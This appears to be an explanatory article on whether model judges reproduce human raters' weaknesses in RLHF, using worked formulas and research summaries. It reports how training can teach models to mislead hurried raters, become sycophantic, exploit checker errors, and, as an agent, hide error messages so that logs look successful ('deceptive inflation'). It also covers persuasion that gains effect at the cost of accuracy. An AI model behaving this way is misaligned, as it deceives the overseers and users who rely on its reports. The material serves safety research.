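# Human evaluator weaknesses that model judges do not reproduce

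## Human raters and the models that replace them

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need judgements of the models' answers. They use these judgements during training to improve a model, and afterwards to measure how good it is. A program can check the answer to a question that has one short right answer, but it usually can't judge an essay, a summary or a piece of advice. For years developers hired people, called human raters, to score such answers or pick the better of two. Since 2023 researchers and companies have handed much of this work to other language models, called model judges.

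Replacing human raters with models matters for AI safety because raters make mistakes, and training can turn those mistakes into habits of the model being trained. People get tired, rush and are swayed by a good story. Model judges may share some or none of these weaknesses, and may have others that people don't. A model that has learned to get wrong answers past hurried people could therefore appear reliable in a test without human raters.

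### How ratings become training

Developers usually use human ratings to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The company used a screening test to select 40 contractors. They first wrote model answers to users' requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, its language model of the time, to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, which used no human labels, the policy, meaning the model under training, wrote answers to about 31,000 requests. The reward model scored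 each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. But Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general.

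A reward model compresses all those preferences into one number per answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out the usual formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A lead of 1.2 points raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 77%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula does not include correctness. Lambert points out that the answer a rater chose is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

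### Correct, approved, rewarded

Suppose a user asks for a short program that finds the median of a list of numbers, and the policy writes two. Program A sorts the list and returns the middle entry, with tidy comments and a confident explanation. It works for lists of odd length but fails for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle numbers. Program B handles both cases but has no explanation. A busy rater tries both on the list 3, 1, 2, gets 2 each time, and prefers A. After many decisions like this one, the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8, which predicts that 77% of raters would choose the broken program. Training then makes the policy more likely to write programs like A.

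The example contains three easily confused quantities, to which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give separate symbols in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. R* measures what the developer wants, here a correct program, and is 0 for program A. R^human is the verdict of a person working under ordinary time limits, and is 1 for A. R^train is the score used in training, a cheap automatic substitute for the human verdict, and is 2.0 for A. The three usually agree, or RLHF would be useless. But training updates the policy using only R^train, so wherever R^train differs from R*, training pushes the policy towards the wrong behaviour.

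Measuring such a departure requires a gold label, a correct verdict on the answer established independently of the rater under study. Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a reading test in which three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question, and APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. (One test on a list of four numbers would have exposed program A.) Nobody has a gold label for a letter of condolence or for advice about a quarrel, so researchers can measure a rater's errors only on some kinds of task.

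A researcher with gold labels can count errors by type. For example, two raters might each judge the same 100 answers, 60 of them correct and 40 wrong.

| Gold label | Answers | First rater accepts | Second rater accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 48 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts. It is 25% for the first rater (10 of 40) and 5% for the second (2 of 40). Both raters have the same accuracy, matching the gold label on 84 of the 100 answers (54 + 30 for the first, 46 + 38 for the second). They are still not interchangeable for training, because the first rater accepts wrong answers five times as often, while the second is stricter and rejects 14 of the 60 correct answers.

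### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model that receives one or more answers with instructions for judging them, and returns a verdict. In their survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe judges that score one answer at a time, compare two, or rank a whole list. Many judges also write out their reasons. A judge's verdicts can differ between formats. For example, it may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side.

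The instructions for a model judge can be short. Lambert reprints a well-known set from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The judge must be impartial, weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, ignore the order and length of the two answers, and explain itself before giving a verdict. The warnings about order and length suggest which errors the designers expected from a model, and the instructions include no warning about haste.

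Reward models and model judges both stand in for people, but they get their verdicts from different places. A reward model of the InstructGPT kind learns from the recorded choices of particular raters. If those raters favored tidy, confident programs that didn't work, a reward model that predicts their choices well will favor them too. Wen and colleagues likewise say that R^train inherits the weaknesses of R^human. A prompted model judge relies on general training and a page of instructions instead of those raters' choices, so it may lack their bias entirely.

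Model judges are not entirely independent of human raters. Most chat models that serve as judges have had some preference training themselves, so human tastes can reach their verdicts indirectly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a system that falls between the two. The laboratory reports that it has dropped conventional reward models, which require extensive human labelling. For tasks that no program can check, the policy itself scores answers against written criteria, and the same reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. People still contribute "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It is hard to guess from the design how much human error such a judge retains.

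### Why researchers replace people, and how often

The most obvious reason to replace human raters with models is cost. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference at about $1, and sometimes above $10, compared with less than one cent for a model's. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, with a human-labelled example costing $1.30 and a synthetic one costing one to two cents, including generating the text as well as judging it. Human raters are also slow, whereas a model judge can start immediately. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human preference data delivers it in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers must book raters for mathematics or programming weeks ahead.

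Banerjee and colleagues tested their judge's repeatability by giving it each pair of answers 32 times, in random order. On average, 92% of its votes on helpfulness and 88% of its votes on summaries matched the majority for that pair. The judge was consistent, but a judge that always preferred the longer answer would score 100%, and repeating the vote would not remove that systematic error. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) also note, in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, that a company may retrain or retire a commercial model at any time, after which nobody can rerun the comparison.

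This would matter little if people found model judges' verdicts absurd, but mostly they don't. Banerjee and colleagues had two co-authors judge 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the two agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the model judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the model judge agreed with them more often, at 78% and 66%. Fifty comparisons is a small sample, but the results are typical of the evidence for replacing human raters, which is usually that a model judge agrees with a person about as often as a second person does.

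Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 models with people on 20 collections of human judgements and found that agreement varied widely. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, reached 0.84 on one test of whether an answer follows instructions and 0.01 on judgements of medical safety. These models are now old, and the exact numbers will have changed. Bavaresco and colleagues also caution that a model and a person may agree because the same bias affects both, and this still applies. High agreement is therefore poor evidence about whether a judge shares human weaknesses, because the judge could be accurate or could make the same mistakes as people.

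The same difficulty affects the main result of Banerjee and colleagues. With equal budgets, models trained on synthetic preferences did as well as or better than models trained on human ones, and got most of their improvement from the first few hundred dollars spent. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at about $13,000, and not for every model. But a model judged each comparison, so if people notice something in an answer that models overlook, this experiment had little chance of showing it.

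In research, model judges are already replacing human raters. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four leading conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used model judges. By 2025 the share had risen to 46%, while the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their model judge against people. Medicine adopted model judges later but faster. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 7 studies that used them in 2024, 81 in 2025, and 46 in the first two months of 2026. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, report that the practice has spread to the social sciences and that doubts about its validity have also grown.

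Researchers still use human raters, but in a smaller share of papers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for ACL, a large conference on language processing. In 2023, 192 of its 289 papers on longer texts used human evaluation, compared with 351 of 806 in 2025. The share fell from two thirds to 44%, although the number of papers using human evaluation nearly doubled. These evaluations were often poorly documented, and only around half of the papers that Mei and colleagues analysed included the guidelines for raters. Less is known about what happens inside companies. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown, and that the industry still regards human data as a considerable advantage.

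### The weaknesses at issue

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and synthetic data is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. This is good advice for random mistakes, which cancel out over many ratings. It is less useful for weaknesses that most people share, because those push ratings in one direction and are the ones that training can exploit.

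The most obvious weakness of human raters is lack of time. Wen and colleagues gave theirs three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage several thousand words long, and raters that rushed check whatever is quick to check. A well-made argument can persuade raters to accept a wrong answer, and so can emotion, when an answer comforts, alarms or flatters them. Fatigue changes verdicts over a long session. Lambert notes that preferences may shift as someone labels many examples in a row, although training treats every label as independent. People also tend to trust confident explanations, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long-winded or sycophantic (agreeable to the user at the expense of accuracy).

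*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), which compares people and model judges on long answers with references, suggests that the judges reproduce some of these human weaknesses but not all. In some of its data, features of the citations swayed people and model judges in much the same way. Elsewhere, the judges responded to superficial features such as the year of a citation or the length of the answer, or differed from people in how they penalised inconsistent citations. Researchers therefore have to check, for each weakness separately, whether model judges share it, lack it, or make some other error in its place, and which failures of a trained model they would miss by testing without people.

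## Theory: training exploits the errors of whichever rater it has

Whether a rater is a person or a model, one can treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error:

score = true quality + error

A rater's errors do harm when they favor one kind of answer over another, because training then makes the policy produce more of that kind. An error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because training depends only on the differences between scores. A rater who gives every answer half a point too much, for example, still ranks the answers correctly. If people and model judges favor different kinds of answers, the same training method will produce different policies depending on which of them does the rating.

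### How training magnifies an error

Developers rarely train a policy on the score alone, since it could lose its general abilities while picking up a few high-scoring tricks. They subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the policy's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to reach higher scores.

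The best policy under this rule has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the quantity score − β × log(new probability / starting probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the standard result:

new probability ∝ (starting probability) × exp(score/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get actual probabilities, one computes the right-hand side for every answer and divides each by the total.

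In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use this result to study imperfect scores (they write λ for β). Since the score is the sum of true quality and the rater's error, the exponential splits into exp(true quality/β) × exp(error/β), and only the second factor depends on the rater's mistakes. They prove that the loss in true quality, compared with training on perfect scores, depends on that factor. An error's influence therefore grows exponentially as the error gets larger or β gets smaller.

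An example with invented scores shows how much this can matter. Suppose some of the starting model's answers are correct, some are plainly wrong, and a few are persuasively wrong, like the tidy, confidently explained program that failed on even-length lists.

| Kind of answer | Starting share | True quality | Person's score | Model judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
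| Plainly wrong | 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Persuasively wrong | 10% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The person overrates persuasively wrong answers by 1.3 points and the model judge by 0.2. With β = 0.5 and the person's scores, the correct answers get a weight of 0.60 × e^2 = 4.43, the plainly wrong ones 0.30 × e^0.4 = 0.45, and the persuasively wrong ones 0.10 × e^3 = 2.01. The total is 6.89, so the persuasively wrong share is 2.01/6.89, or about 29%. With the model judge's scores, the last weight is only 0.10 × e^0.8 = 0.22 and the share is about 4%. The same calculation for other values of β gives this table:

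| β | Correct, trained on person | Persuasively wrong, trained on person | Person's average score | Correct, trained on model judge | Persuasively wrong, trained on model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 0.81 | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 18% | 0.97 | 76% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 29% | 1.09 | 87% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 55% | 1.27 | 97% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 96% | 1.48 | 99.9% | under 0.1% |

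When the person is the rater, the average score rises all the way down the table, but the share of correct answers rises at first and then falls steeply. A developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress. Below a β of about 0.28, persuasively wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

In this example, the false positive rate rises even though the person's judgement stays the same. Suppose the person accepts every answer that scores above 0.5. Before training, the person accepts 10 of every 40 wrong answers, or 25%, the same rate as the first rater in the previous section's table. After training, the rate is 82% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.25, because nearly all the remaining wrong answers are the kind that fools people. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about AI systems that carry out safety research. It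 argues that if developers train such systems for human approval, the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A false positive rate measured on ordinary answers before training is therefore a poor guide to the rate afterwards.

The model judge does well in this example partly because the policy sometimes answers correctly. Suppose instead that the questions are so hard that the starting model never does, and that 90% of its answers are plainly wrong and 10% are persuasively wrong. The judge still scores the persuasive ones slightly higher, at 0.4 against 0.2. Training at β = 0.25 doubles their share to 20%, and training at β = 0.1 raises it to 45%. So training against even a judge that is hard to fool can make wrong answers more persuasive on questions beyond the policy's ability.

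The mathematical result does not depend on whether the rater is a person or a model. The numbers for the two raters swap if the persuasively wrong answers are replaced with wrong answers that fool only the model judge, for example by citing recent-looking but irrelevant sources. A person who glances at the sources gives such an answer 0.4, and the model judge gives it 1.5. Training on the model judge then raises the share of these answers from 10% to 29% at β = 0.5 and to 55% at β = 0.25, while training on the person cuts it to 4% and 1.5%, respectively.

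The formula describes an ideal optimum, and real training falls short of it. In tests on summarisation and on safe answers to harmful requests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that three common training algorithms gained much less score for a given amount of drift than theory allows. A simpler method called best-of-N, which involves no training, came close to the limit. The developer samples N answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. In the example, the person always prefers a persuasively wrong answer if the sample contains one, which happens 34% of the time with 4 samples and 81% with 16. The model judge picks such an answer only when the sample contains no correct one, which happens less than 2% of the time with 4 samples.

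### The condition for amplifying a rater's bias

The example gives every answer of one kind the same score, but real answers of a kind vary. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition under which training makes an unwanted behavior more common. The behavior they study is sycophancy, and specifically agreeing with a user who has said something false. For each such prompt, they divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Training raises the share of agreeing answers exactly when

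average of exp(score/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(score/β) over correcting answers

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value of theirs means stronger training.) An equivalent statement is that agreement and exp(score/β) have a positive covariance under the starting model, meaning agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high scorers. The size of the change also depends on how mixed the starting model's answers are. If the starting model almost never agrees with a given falsehood, training has little to amplify, even with a biased rater.

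When training is weak, the condition reduces to comparing ordinary averages, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Strong training gives much more weight to the highest scores, which can turn a fall in sycophancy into a rise. Suppose half the starting answers agree with the user. Correcting answers all score 0.5, and agreeing answers usually score 0, but one in twenty is so charming that it scores 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.1, and training at β = 1 reduces their share from 50% to 44%. With stronger training, their share rises to 58% at β = 0.5 and to 95% at β = 0.25, where almost all of them are the charming kind. If sycophancy falls in a short trial run, it may therefore still rise in a longer one.

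A reward model can learn from raters to favor agreeing or correcting answers only through comparisons between the two. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this equals the difference between the two answers' scores. If the average log-odds is positive, the learned scores favor agreement, and weak training makes the policy more sycophantic.

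The learned scores can lean towards correction even when raters choose agreement more often. For example, if 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth because the falsehood is absurd, raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds is slightly negative (0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09), so the learned scores lean towards correction. The derivation assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Where the fit is imperfect, the bias must exceed a threshold that depends on the size of the misfit.

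To see how often the condition holds in practice, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they applied best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. The result is good evidence for the second half of the mechanism, from scores to behavior. It is weaker evidence about people, because the experiment measured bias in finished reward models and collected no human ratings.

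Raters might favor answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as when a chatbot's users rate its replies. If so, training on independent raters' judgments would produce less sycophantic models than training on users' ratings.

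They also derive a remedy, a penalty subtracted from the score of every agreeing answer on prompts that contain a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the two averages in the condition above, or zero if agreement is not being amplified. Applying it requires an automatic detector of agreement, possibly a model judge, and the policy would then also be training against the detector's errors. They acknowledge this risk and have not tested the minimal penalty in training.

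### Raters who see only part of what happened

In the cases so far, the rater saw the whole answer and misjudged it. Many AI systems now act as agents, running commands and browsing the web, and a rater may see only a summary or log of what they did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this case in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater infers what might have happened from the visible part, then scores the agent by the average quality of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. RLHF then selects the policy whose visible record looks best to such a rater, which may not be the policy that performs best.

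The paper's main example is an agent that installs software. If the installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent has added an instruction that discards error messages. A rater who sees no message about the installation can't tell whether the agent never tried to install the software or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user must hunt for the problem. If installation succeeds half the time, an agent that shows errors averages 0.5 (half of 6 minus half of 5), and one that hides them averages 0. But a rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is only a 20% chance of a hidden failure values that log at −1.2, so the agent that hides errors appears to average 2.4. Hiding errors looks better than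 showing them to any rater who puts the chance of a hidden failure below 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better than the best policy because it makes raters overestimate it more. The paper also describes the opposite fault, overjustification, in which the policy does worse work to stop raters from underestimating it. In the paper's example, a successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. If the rater is suspicious of an empty log, the agent learns to print long, detailed logs that the user would rather not have. The paper's theorem covers cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. In those cases, if RLHF prefers a policy that is not truly the best and rejects one that is, the preferred policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

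In small simulations of the two examples, the agent switched between honest and faulty behavior almost exactly where the theory predicted. These toy simulations, which used a synthetic rater, show that the incentive exists but not how strong it is in real products. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment by Wen and colleagues with raters who had little time as evidence that something similar happens with real people.

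An obvious response is to correct for what the rater believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. If the developer knew that these raters believed they had seen a grasp, their approval could count in favor of grasping instead of hovering. In the paper's simulations, accounting for the rater's beliefs fixed the policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the ratings fit more than one set of goals, even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify than those of a simulated rater.

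A model judge that sees only part of the record faces the same ambiguity as a person reading the same log. The two will differ if the judge reads thousands of lines that a person would skip, or if it is more suspicious. In the installation example, a judge that put the chance of a hidden failure at 90% would value the agent that hides errors at 0.3, less than the agent that shows them, so training would not produce the deceptive policy. In the other example, the same suspicion would lead to needlessly long logs, so replacing a trusting person with a suspicious model may replace one failure with another.

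### Why averaging removes only some errors

Developers usually deal with unreliable raters by collecting more ratings. This works for random errors, which are as likely to raise a rating as to lower it. If single ratings of an answer are typically off by 1 point in either direction, the average of 100 independent ratings is typically off by 0.1, and the average of 10,000 by 0.01, because averaging divides the typical error by the square root of the number of ratings. But if every rater also adds 0.3 points for a confident tone, the average of 10,000 ratings of a confident answer is still about 0.3 too high, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share.

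Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect of a bias that affects only some ratings, such as those from raters under strain. If 20% of ratings lean 15 percentage points towards one kind of answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47, however many raters take part. In the Bradley–Terry formula this is a score difference of only 0.12, but training multiplies the odds between the two answers by exp(0.12/β), which is 1.6 at β = 0.25 and 3.3 at β = 0.1. The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real raters.

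The same limit applies to averaging over reward models instead of people. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as a developer averages more reward models, drawn independently from the same source, the trained policy approaches the one that the source's average score would produce. That policy is correct if the average score is correct, but it reproduces any bias the models have in common. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) had already reported experiments in which averaging several reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it, because all the models made similar mistakes on some kinds of answer. Groups of models that differed from the first stage of training did better than groups that differed only in the last stage, presumably because they shared fewer mistakes.

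*Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of experiments with deliberately faulty automatic checkers, concludes that random errors mostly delay learning.

*Checking the Checkers* reports that systematic errors do limited or gradual damage when the policy cannot trigger them. False positives that the policy can reliably trigger are much more harmful, because they leave it stuck at a poor level or make its performance collapse. The review also found that a checker's accuracy before training only roughly predicts the outcome. In one case, a far more accurate checker improved the trained policy by just 0.8 points.

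A trick's effect on training also depends on how reliably it works. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checkers wrongly accepted answers with a particular feature, such as the word "python". When this trick worked every time, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policy stopped using the trick and learned almost normally. The formula suggests why. A wrong answer that passes half the time scores 0.5 on average, which is less than the 1 scored by a correct answer that always passes. By the same reasoning, a persuasive style that fools people only occasionally is dangerous mainly on questions where the policy has no correct answer to give.

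Random errors can also do some harm. Because developers have a limited number of ratings, a reward model trained on them can absorb accidental patterns, which then act as systematic errors during training. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, found signs of this when they compared labels from paid crowdworkers, a single GPT-4 prompt, and a pool of 13 simulated raters with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did, but its labels varied much less. With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, the policy improved at first, then got worse as training continued. With the single GPT-4 prompt it did not get worse, so a researcher who relied on that prompt would have concluded that much longer training was safe.

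This old result needs careful interpretation because, in the GPT-4 condition, the same judge supplied the training labels and graded the outcome. If GPT-4 systematically favored some kind of bad answer, the policy could have learned to produce such answers, and the grades would have kept rising. The experiment shows that a consistent judge removes one source of trouble, but it can't show whether that judge is biased.

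*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that asking people the same question more often reduces random error, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions. The post proposes a rule for debates, in which two AI advisers argue before a judge. The adviser who disputes a claim may overrule the human answers on a small fraction of questions, so the claim survives only if its support doesn't depend on those few answers. It is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over, because people might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet while trained advisers steer the debate towards that 1%.

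### Two ways to miss a failure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether RLHF makes a chatbot's wrong answers more persuasive, and uses a model judge to save money. The researcher will miss different things depending on whether the judge is used to train the chatbot or to evaluate it.

If the model judge does the training, the failure may never arise. In the example at β = 0.25, training on the model judge reduces persuasively wrong answers from 10% to 1.5%, whereas training on people would have raised them to 55%. The researcher finds no problem, and even a careful examiner could not find one in this policy. The finding is true of the laboratory policy and of a product trained in the same way with the same judge, but it is not evidence about a product that learns from human ratings or from its users' approval after release.

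The other possibility is that people's ratings trained the policy and a model judge examines it. The failure is now present, and the judge may well catch the wrong answers. It can't measure what those answers do to people. Suppose, as before, that a person accepts any answer that scores above 0.5, and that the model judge applies the same rule to its own scores:

| Policy trained on the person's scores | Before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
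|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the model judge accepts, all of them correct | 60% | 64% | 44% |
| Answers a person accepts | 70% | 94% | 99% |
| Wrong answers a person accepts, as a share of all answers | 10% | 29% | 55% |

At β = 0.5 the judge's scores correctly show a small improvement in accuracy, from 60% to 64%, but the share of answers that are wrong and that people believe has nearly tripled. At β = 0.25 the scores show accuracy falling to 44%, but a policy whose mistakes are obvious could have the same accuracy. Users would soon learn to check that policy's answers or stop asking, whereas they would accept almost everything the policy in the table told them. To tell the two policies apart, a researcher needs gold labels to establish which answers are wrong, and people to show which of those they believe.

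## Experiments with people: persuasion, explanations and confirmation bias

The scores in those examples were invented. Since 2022, researchers have run several experiments on how real people respond to language model output. Most had gold labels or fact-checks, so they show which mistakes people missed.

### Political persuasion

The largest experiments concerned politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group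 that had no persuasive conversation.

One of their methods for making a model more persuasive closely resembles the training described earlier. They trained GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to act as a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change a person's mind, instead of how much the person would like it. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect, which is best-of-N selection again. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The largest gain from training for persuasion was 51%. Commercial models that had already had extensive training gained only about 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too alike to leave much choice.

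Instructions alone also made the model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight, including instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, and draw out the listener's views before arguing. The most effective was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral appeals and drawing people out did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point.

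The researchers then checked the facts. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers. It found 81% of the claims more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
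|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies by predicted belief change (open Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 compared with August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or roughly six or seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was about 6 claims, of which 16%, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

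People did not seem to find falsehoods especially convincing. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. The researchers also found no link between inaccurate claims and greater persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. If so, the human weakness is that people don't discount false claims enough to offset the advantage of making more claims. That is enough for training to do damage, because selecting replies for their effect on such people rewards adding claims but not checking them.

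These experiments are only indirect evidence about raters. A change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, since questions like housing policy have no agreed correct answer and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. Raters also usually read a single reply instead of holding a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues did test single 200-word messages, and their figures imply that most of the effect remains when people only read: the messages moved people by about 7 points, compared with a little over 10 for a conversation with the same model.

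Telling a model to use many facts may not make other models more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same fact-heavy instruction to seven mostly newer models, which argued with some of the study's 19,145 participants about the US minimum wage or college fees for illegal immigrants. The models changed more minds than campaign advertisements did, but the instruction did not make them more persuasive overall. It may have raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect slightly, from 17 to 20 percentage points, but it cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11.

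Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Using sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people were persuaded, whereas urging them to do something, such as sign a petition, was strongly related. The techniques were not randomly assigned, so these are only correlations. Still, while both studies find that people can be persuaded, they disagree about what makes a model's argument persuasive. A list of human weaknesses compiled with one generation of models may therefore miss weaknesses that the next generation exploits.

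### Explanations and overreliance

Exam questions have gold labels, so researchers can use them to measure overreliance, which is people's acceptance of a system's answer when it is wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 Americans a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered only about half of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the models were more accurate than that.

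The participants' estimates also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, they gave the right one the higher probability about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was long (typically 64 to 115 words) than when it was short (24 to 34 words), but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

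When people gave their own answer to a multiple-choice question, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so deferring to the model was reasonable on these questions. Today's models would answer most such questions correctly, so people's high estimates would be more accurate, but people would be no better at spotting the remaining errors.

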